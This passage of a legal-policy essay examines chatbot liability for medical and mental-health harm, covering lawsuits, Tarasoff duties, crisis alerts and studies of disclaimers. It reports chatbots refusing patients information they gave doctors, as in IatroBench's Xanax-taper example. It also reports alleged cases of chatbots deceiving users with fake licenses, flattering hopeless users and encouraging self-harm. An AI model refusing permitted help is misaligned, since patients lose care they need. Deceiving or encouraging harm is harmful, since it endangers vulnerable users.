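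Two later suits show that the theory can apply even when the user has a doctor. Al Bayan's *«تشات جي بي تي» متهم بمزاولة الطب دون ترخيص* (2026), citing CBS News, describes a San Francisco suit by a 39-year-old man from Washington state with a history of depression and symptoms of bipolar disorder. He alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose drugs and doses and reassured him when he decided not to follow his doctor's instructions. He spent several weeks in psychiatric care in 2025, first voluntarily and then involuntarily, and says that ChatGPT kept advising him after he left. Law360 reports that Bowen Wan's parents also accuse OpenAI of unlicensed practice. In both cases a doctor's liability would be irrelevant, because the chatbot allegedly replaced the doctor's advice with its own.

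States can bring simpler cases when a chatbot claims to have a license. According to ArentFox Schiff, the Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character.AI in May 2026, alleging that its characters posed as licensed medical professionals and that one gave a made-up license number. If the state can prove that a character falsely claimed to have a license, it doesn't have to draw a difficult line between information and medicine. Character.AI can respond that its characters are fiction and that it tells users so, but that defense is harder to make when a character gives a made-up license number to someone seeking help.

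Kentucky took another approach when it sued Character.AI in January 2026, relying mainly on consumer protection law. The state has to show that the company misled families about the service, not that anyone practiced medicine. That is easier to prove, but it holds the company only to a duty to be honest, which is less than a professional owes.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah has tried giving an AI system part of a doctor's authority. In January 2026 the state announced a pilot in which Doctronic, a health technology company, could renew some prescriptions without a doctor approving each one. Utah relaxed its usual rules to allow this. After a patient identifies himself, the system checks his prescription history, asks about his health, and either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers him to a doctor.

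The pilot covered about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions and excluded riskier ones such as opioid painkillers. Doctors were to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class before the system worked alone. Doctronic also took out malpractice insurance for the AI.

This arrangement comes closer to meeting the four conditions than anything else a patient can use without a clinician. The system controls the renewal, works on a narrow task that doctors have checked, and has a record of the patient's prescriptions. The insurance gives an injured patient a realistic source of compensation. Utah got these safeguards because Doctronic needed the state's permission, but OpenAI doesn't need permission to let ChatGPT discuss the same drugs.

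The pilot is also much easier to supervise than a general-purpose chatbot because a human prescriber has already chosen the drug and the system mostly has to decide whether anything has changed. It can still miss changes that a doctor renewing a blood pressure drug might notice, such as swollen ankles that the patient did not think to mention. If no doctor sees the patient for years, the drug's manufacturer might also have to ask whether it can still rely on prescribers to pass on new warnings.

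### The duty to protect other people

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist he was going to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist alerted the campus police, who questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the likely victim. Under California's current statute, therapists can meet this duty by making reasonable efforts to notify the victim and the police.

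Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, counts 29 states that require therapists to warn or protect potential victims, 17 that permit them to, and four that do neither. Lior argues that AI companies should have a narrow version of this duty when their own systems have flagged a dangerous user.

Lior's main example is a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI suspended an 18-year-old's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over disturbing conversations. Its staff discussed telling the authorities but decided not to, because the messages did not meet the company's threshold of an immediate risk of serious physical harm to others. On February 10, 2026, the user carried out the shooting. Nine people died, including the shooter. Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits*, reported 30 new suits over the shooting.

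The case resembles *Tarasoff* because people at OpenAI had looked at the account and judged it dangerous enough to suspend. Lior adds that warning would be easier for an AI company than for a therapist, because the company has weaker legal duties of confidentiality. Lior is right about the law, but users may confide in a chatbot because they expect nobody to find out, and weak legal protection does not make disclosure less harmful to them.

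Poddar's therapist also knew whom he meant to kill. Unless the Tumbler Ridge messages named a target, OpenAI could have warned only the police, and some courts require an identifiable victim before they recognize a duty. A woman's California suit over her stalker is closer to *Tarasoff*. She alleges that OpenAI knew he was dangerous, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*.

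OpenAI disputes any such duty in the Florida State University case. A gunman killed two people and wounded six there in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was killed, sued in May 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that prosecutors say ChatGPT advised the accused gunman, Phoenix Ikner, on weapons and on the time and place of the attack. A survivor, Reese Gourley, filed another suit in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

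Law360 reported that in September, OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Joshi's suit, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Joshi replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

OpenAI's argument about warnings has good support but addresses only part of the case. People ordinarily have no duty to control what others do, and a Florida appellate court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* even for psychiatrists in *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991). It is also less clear than in Tumbler Ridge what OpenAI "could have known" if no employee had read Ikner's messages. But Joshi also says ChatGPT helped with the attack, and a company that helps a dangerous person cannot defend itself by saying it had no duty to intervene.

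The greatest difficulty with a duty to protect is predicting who will be violent. Even trained therapists are bad at this, and they have only a few dozen patients each. Suppose one in a million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users is planning an attack, and a detector finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 10,000 of everyone else. Each week it would correctly flag about 1,080 people and wrongly flag about 120,000. Human reviewers could remove many of the errors, but they would have to read the private conversations of people who had done nothing wrong, including novelists and angry teenagers. If OpenAI passed even a tenth of the false alarms to the police, officers would visit 12,000 innocent people a week.

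Lior would limit the duty to conversations that automated systems have already flagged, which would reduce the need for general surveillance. A company might then flag fewer conversations to avoid learning of threats, but Lior expects courts to reject such willful blindness now that the danger is well known. A duty limited to cases like Tumbler Ridge, where employees had read the messages and suspended the account, would avoid most false alarms but miss attackers whom nobody had noticed.

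### Alerts to a chosen contact

When the person in danger is the user, the company may have nobody to warn. Lior discusses the case of Jonathan Gavalas, whose father sued Google in March 2026, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had encouraged his son to kill himself so that he could be with it. According to the complaint, Google's systems flagged the account 38 times in five weeks, but Google never restricted it. Lior suggests that even adult users might need to name an emergency contact.

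OpenAI has since added such a feature, called Trusted Contact, for situations of serious distress, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI sued over alleged ChatGPT role in Florida State University shooting*. An adult user names someone in advance, and the company can alert that person if the user later seems to be in danger. The user's agreement removes much of the objection to breaking a confidence. The contact can also help in ways an on-screen crisis message cannot, such as visiting or staying the night.

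The feature works only for people who have someone to name and are willing to name them. Someone like Sophie Rottenberg, who hid her suicidal thoughts from her therapist, might not name anyone. A choice can also become dangerous later. A woman may have named a husband who has since become violent, or a man with paranoid delusions may come to believe that his contact is plotting against him. The feature would be safer if OpenAI regularly asked users to confirm their choice and let them change it without telling the old contact.

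A false alert to a contact does less harm than an unnecessary police visit, but it still reveals that the user has been talking about despair. A user whose sister gets an alert about a dark short story may be embarrassed and turn the feature off. A suicidal user may stop confiding in ChatGPT if an earlier alert led to a humiliating argument at home. But if the company waits for near certainty, it will miss people who express despair indirectly. A short message that the user may need support, with no quotations, limits the loss of privacy but gives the contact little idea of how urgent the danger is.

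Offering alerts may create a duty under section 323. A father who knows that OpenAI will contact him if his adult son is in danger may rely on the alerts and check on him less often, as the mother in *Florence* relied on the crossing guard. If OpenAI's reviewers then carelessly ignored a clear threat of suicide, the father could argue that the family would have been safer without the promise. OpenAI could reduce that risk by telling contacts that it will miss some emergencies and that the lack of an alert does not mean the user is safe.

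## Whether warnings and gatekeepers protect people at risk

A warning protects a user only if the person who receives it, whether the user or a contact she has chosen, acts on it. People who want developers to warn users directly assume that users will take notice, while those who would rely on a doctor, a business or a parent assume that this intermediary will learn of the danger in time and that users without one will not lose much. Researchers have tested parts of these assumptions, but mostly on ordinary adults rather than people in crisis.

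### Telling good advice from bad

Users who could spot bad medical advice would have little need of a warning about it. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether lay people can spot it. They collected 150 patient questions and the doctors' replies from HealthTap, a telemedicine site, and had GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, answer the same questions. Based on reviews by four physicians, they classed 56% of the AI's answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy.

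In one experiment, 98 people each read ten answers and guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written them. They were right about half the time, and felt about as confident when wrong as when right. In another, 96 people rated the answers without knowing who wrote them.

| Rating by lay readers | Doctors' answers | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
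| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

The readers trusted low-accuracy AI answers about as much as doctors' answers, since the small differences between those two columns were not statistically significant.

A third experiment, with 100 people, added labels attributing the answers to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The labels had little effect overall. People trusted high-accuracy AI answers less when they were labeled as coming from an AI rather than a doctor, but there was no detectable difference for low-accuracy answers. If that result holds more widely, a notice that advice comes from an AI would make people trust accurate advice less without protecting them from inaccurate advice.

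GPT-3 is long out of date, and its answers averaged only about 40 words. The participants imagined they were patients, and the low-accuracy group included answers that most reviewers had marked only as "maybe" accurate. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but users who rarely see an error have less reason to look for one.

People did better in a survey reported in *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026). The 115 participants, mostly in Germany, Britain and Switzerland, judged 15 invented chatbot answers about problems such as chest pain and a child's fever. Depending on the answer, 62% to 87% of participants believed the accurate ones and 11% to 36% believed the inaccurate ones. Some inaccurate answers were easy to spot, such as a claim that heartburn is never dangerous. The most convincing inaccurate answer blamed a headache with visual disturbance on eye strain or dehydration.

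### Disclaimers

Seven of the 15 answers in Denecke and Gabarron's survey carried a disclaimer, for example that the advice was no substitute for a professional opinion. Depending on which of these seven they had read, 50% to 89% of participants said they would seek a second opinion. Participants were most likely to say so after reading three inaccurate answers, two of which had no disclaimer. They seem to have reacted mainly to the advice itself. But the survey cannot isolate the effect of the disclaimers, because their wording varied and everyone saw the same answers in the same order.

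Making a disclaimer more prominent may not help much either. In *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026), 52 people gave 378 ratings of short texts that had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold, or in a banner at the top. Placement had no significant effect on how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. This measure was poor, since people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the 3.40 for bold type. In written comments, some participants took the disclaimer as a sign that the AI was honest about its limits and trusted the AI more.

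Models now rarely add the traditional medical disclaimer. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models released between 2022 and 2025 on 500 common patient questions, asking each question three times. They counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional. These appeared in 26.3% of answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the only 2022 model tested, and in 0.97% of answers from the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave none.

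The early disclaimers also varied by topic. GPT-3.5 Turbo added one to 81% of its answers about mental health but to 0.3% of those about medication safety and drug interactions. The patient asking about Paxlovid and verapamil would therefore almost never have seen one, even in 2022.

Sharma and colleagues did not count advice to see a doctor, which is still very common. In *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels*, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave 227 real patient questions to four models in July 2025, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. All four models gave more urgent advice for more urgent problems, according to GPT-4o's ratings, which agreed moderately well with those of two doctors.

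A referral is more useful than a disclaimer because it tells the patient what to do next. But three of the four models usually gave an outright referral even when the raters thought the problem could wait or the patient could treat it. Someone who has been told to see a doctor for a dozen minor complaints may pay less attention to that advice when the problem is serious. A referral is also less useful to someone who has trouble getting to see a doctor.

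### Reminders that the user is talking to a machine

Lawmakers have shown more interest in a different message, a reminder that the chatbot is not human. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran a large experiment on such reminders in July 2026. They had 1,500 British adults chat briefly with a bot that argued for a government policy, and measured support for the policy on a 100-point scale before and after. The bot had instructions to persuade people with facts and to hide that it was trying to. Participants were randomly assigned to one of three groups:

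| What participants saw | Average shift toward the bot's position |
|---|---|
| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A card and a constant banner stating that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the bot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made no meaningful difference, even though nearly everyone who saw it remembered it. In all three groups, 98% to 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI, so the label added nothing to what they knew. Revealing the bot's aim, which people hadn't known, cut its influence roughly in half.

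Labels can work when people do not already know the source. In two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, warning labels on AI-generated images in social media posts reduced belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations, a small but clear effect. People scrolling past a picture may not realize that an AI made it, but chatbot users usually know they are talking to an AI.

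These results suggest that a warning about how the chatbot tends to behave would help at-risk users more than a reminder that it is an AI. Many users would learn something new from a notice that the chatbot often agrees with people, even when they are hopeless or mistaken. Such a notice is also close to the warning that the allegations in the San Francisco cases call for. But the comparison is loose, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested opinions about policy in one short conversation and disclosed a deliberate instruction to persuade. A chatbot's habit of agreeing is usually a side effect of training, and a person who has confided in it for months may not want to believe the notice. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that the effect of such a disclosure may fade as people get used to it.

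In a February 2026 opinion paper, Celeste Campos-Castillo and Linnea Laestadius, who study media and public health, argued that frequently reminding people they are talking to a chatbot could worsen the distress of those who are already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Someone who turns to a chatbot because she has no one else may take the reminder as confirmation that she is alone. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and they do not oppose all reminders. Michigan State University (2026) reports that they want researchers to find the best wording and learn how reminders affect emotional dependence.

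### The notices that California and New York require

Two states required reminders before anyone had settled those questions. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to show a notice at the start of every session and at least every three hours after that. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*, the notice must tell users of all ages that the AI is a computer program unable to feel human emotions.

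California's version is SB 243, which the governor approved in October 2025 (California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025)). The California Business and Professions Code's *§ 22602* (2025) requires an operator to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person would otherwise be misled into thinking it was human. An operator that knows a user is a minor must always make this disclosure and repeat it every three hours, according to the law firm Davis Polk. SB 243 also requires a notice that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors, which implies a danger but does not specify it.

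According to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims, SB 243 covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can keep up a relationship over many conversations, but exempts customer service bots. A general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT may or may not be covered. Its developer can describe it as a tool for work and study, but the definition also depends on what a chatbot can do, and many people use ChatGPT as a confidant.

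The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that telling most adults only that a companion is artificial will do little for them. New York's line about emotions may do more, because a user who knows that a character is software can still believe that it loves her. The schedule is a weakness, because a user who opens the app three times a day sees about 90 identical notices a month, while one who stays for two and a half hours during a crisis sees only one, before the conversation starts.

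Both laws also require operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts or an intention to harm themselves. In California, the procedure must include referring the user to a crisis service, such as a hotline. This referral is more likely than a routine reminder to appear when the user needs it, and it offers a person to talk to. Its benefit depends on whether the user contacts the service, which cannot be determined by counting referrals, as the dispute over Adam Raine's referrals shows.

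California's official figures may not show whether users act on crisis referrals. Most of SB 243's duties began on January 1, 2026, but annual reports are not due until July 2027. Operators will have to report how many crisis referrals they issued, but not how many users called. They must also use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thoughts, but Davis Polk notes that the law does not specify which ones. If one company reports twice as many referrals as another, it may have more users in crisis, a more sensitive detector, or a chatbot that makes users' distress worse.

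### How answers change when a doctor asks

Sending users to a professional can harm them if the chatbot then tells them less. Gringras (2026), in *IatroBench*, tried to measure this harm with 60 medical scenarios in which the useful answer was likely to conflict with a model's safety training. Six models answered each scenario ten times, for 3,600 responses. The scenarios included 22 matched pairs, in which a patient and a doctor asked about essentially the same case.

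In one pair, a patient has taken the sedative alprazolam (Xanax) every day for three years. His psychiatrist has retired, his family doctor will not prescribe the drug, and the next appointment is six weeks away. He has ten days of pills left, knows that stopping suddenly can cause seizures, and asks for a schedule for cutting down. In all five graded answers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 refused to give him one. When a psychiatrist asked about such a patient, the model gave a schedule all five times.

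The refusals did give useful advice. Each one warned the patient about stopping suddenly, listed signs of an emergency and suggested ways to get a temporary prescription, including through a pharmacist or urgent care. Ten days is also too short for a safe withdrawal, as the model told the psychiatrist. A cautious doctor might well advise getting more pills and worry that a schedule would tempt the patient to manage alone. The refusal does the most harm if he tries every suggestion and none works.

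Gringras scored each answer from 0 to 4 for harmful omissions, with 4 meaning that the model refused to engage at all. The size of the gap between patients and doctors depended heavily on which AI system did the scoring:

| Scorer | Average gap, five models | Gap for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, following a detailed protocol | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, following a simpler rubric | 0.22 | 0.06 |

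A positive number means that patients got less complete answers. Both averages were statistically significant, but in Gemini's scores most of the gap came from one model, Meta's Llama 4, which also scored badly on doctors' questions. Two other AI judges' scores showed smaller gaps that could be due to chance. Gringras left OpenAI's GPT-5.2 out of the averages because it returned blank answers to a third of the doctors' questions in the matched pairs.

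The scorers differed mainly in how they treated a referral. Under the simpler rubric, an answer that gives the patient one workable next step can score no worse than 1, and going to the emergency department counts as such a step if the patient has not ruled it out. Gemini found no harmful omission in 477 of the 551 answers where Opus found one. When two physicians applied the simpler rubric to a sample of answers, their scores matched Gemini's about as closely as they matched each other's. The benchmark's results therefore depend on whether a company has done enough for someone by telling him to find a professional, a question that also divides lawyers.

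Gringras separately checked whether the answers included specific steps that a good answer should contain, having marked in advance which steps were likely to conflict with safety training, such as giving a withdrawal schedule. The models included 68.9% of those steps for patients and 82.0% for doctors. For the other steps, such as confirming that stopping suddenly is dangerous, the figures were almost equal, at 71.2% and 72.9%. This is the best evidence that models leave out steps selectively, since a model that wrote worse answers for patients overall would have left out more of both kinds. However, it comes from only eight of the 22 pairs, and Opus did the grading.

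Gringras's legal paper *Defensive AI* treats the withholding as clearly documented, but *IatroBench* supports a more modest conclusion. The two versions of each question also differed in wording and in some clinical details, and the doctor's version implied that a professional would supervise the patient. Some of the difference in answers is reasonable, because a doctor can monitor a patient's withdrawal. The results did not support Gringras's prediction that models with more safety training would show larger gaps. The answers date from February 2026, and newer models may behave differently.

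### People with no clinician to ask

A cautious answer does little harm if the user can show it to a doctor the next day, but more if they can't. Reis and colleagues cite a survey that found people without regular primary care particularly likely to seek medical advice from chatbots. DeVerna and colleagues add that a chatbot may be the only affordable source of advice for someone who faces a language barrier or has no access to care. Etkin and Joralemon note that even people with a doctor may need help between appointments.

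Lack of access to care is only one reason people ask chatbots about their health. In KFF's March poll, 65% of those who had used AI for health advice said wanting quick information was a major reason, and 36% said they were more comfortable looking things up privately. Requiring a clinician's involvement would take away that speed and privacy, including from people who could see a doctor but are too ashamed to raise the subject.

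The loss may be smaller than a model's medical knowledge suggests. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people to work through medical scenarios with either a chatbot or a source of their own choice. Gringras reports that the models identified the conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, yet people who used them did no better than those who chose their own source. The models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, are now old. The comparison group could use sources such as a search engine, so the result does not show that a chatbot is useless to someone with no other help.

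The people who depend most on chatbots may also get the worst answers. DeVerna and colleagues cite research showing that models are substantially less accurate and less consistent in languages other than English. A Spanish speaker without insurance may therefore need a warning more than a patient with a family doctor does, and may also lose more if the chatbot refuses to answer. DeVerna and colleagues also worry that offering imperfect chatbots to underserved communities could weaken the incentive to provide human care.

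### A worked chain from danger to protection

To protect a user, an intermediary must know that the person uses a chatbot, warn her about it, and persuade her to heed the warning. The proportion of users protected is the share whose intermediary knows, multiplied by the share of those users who are warned, multiplied by the share of those warned who heed the warning.

Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous mental health advice to 1,000 young people, and 16% of them have told a trusted adult, roughly the share of young users who had done so in the survey by McBain and colleagues. Suppose also that half of those adults give a useful warning, and that 60% of the young people who hear it follow it. These last two figures are invented for illustration. Then 0.16 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.048, so the adults' warnings protect 48 of the 1,000.

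| Link | Assumed share | Number protected if this link alone reached 100% |
|---|---|---|
| A trusted adult knows of the use | 16% (survey) | 300 |
| The adult gives a useful warning | 50% (invented) | 96 |
| The young person heeds it | 60% (invented) | 80 |

Doubling any one of the shares would double the result, but only the first has room to grow much further. Better training for doctors and better leaflets for parents would improve the second share, which could raise the total from 48 to at most 96. If a routine question about chatbots raised the first share to 50%, the total would be 150. The same weakness appears in other groups. Many doctors have never heard a patient mention AI, and many parents do not know that their child uses a chatbot.

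The chain probably overstates protection for those in most danger because it treats the links as independent. A young person who tells her mother about the chatbot may also be more willing to listen to her. One who hides the chatbot may be more isolated or more attached to it. In the Wan case, the family alleges that the chatbot encouraged the secrecy.

A direct warning skips the first link. If all 1,000 users see it, only 4.8% need to heed it to protect as many people as the adults do. Heeding rates are probably lower for on-screen warnings than for warnings from a person. In a randomized trial of skin cancer apps, *Effect of Teledermatologist Supervision in AI Skin Cancer Apps on Patients’ Trust*, participants had about 1.7 times the odds of a stronger intention to follow the advice when a dermatologist supervised the AI. But even if only 10% of users heeded the on-screen warning, it would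 protect 100 people. Using both approaches would protect about 143 people if 10% of the 952 whom the adults did not protect heeded the on-screen warning.

The direct warning can also lead users to disregard good advice, which the chain leaves out. Suppose the 1,000 users who received bad advice are among 10,000 who asked similar questions, and the other 9,000 received good advice. If a general warning leads 10% of each group to disregard the answer, 100 people avoid bad advice and 900 give up good advice. A doctor or well-informed parent could often tell good advice from bad. The developer can reduce the loss of good advice by warning only when a conversation shows signs of danger, and by telling users to check the answer rather than ignore it, though checking is hardest for those with nobody to ask.

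A warning that one user in ten heeds could prevent a great many injuries when more than a billion people use the service, which is a good reason to require it. But in court, a family that has to prove that its relative would probably have heeded the warning can't rely on that figure, because nine users in ten would not have. In a state without a heeding presumption, such as California, the family would need evidence about the person who died, such as messages in which he asked the chatbot whether he could trust it.
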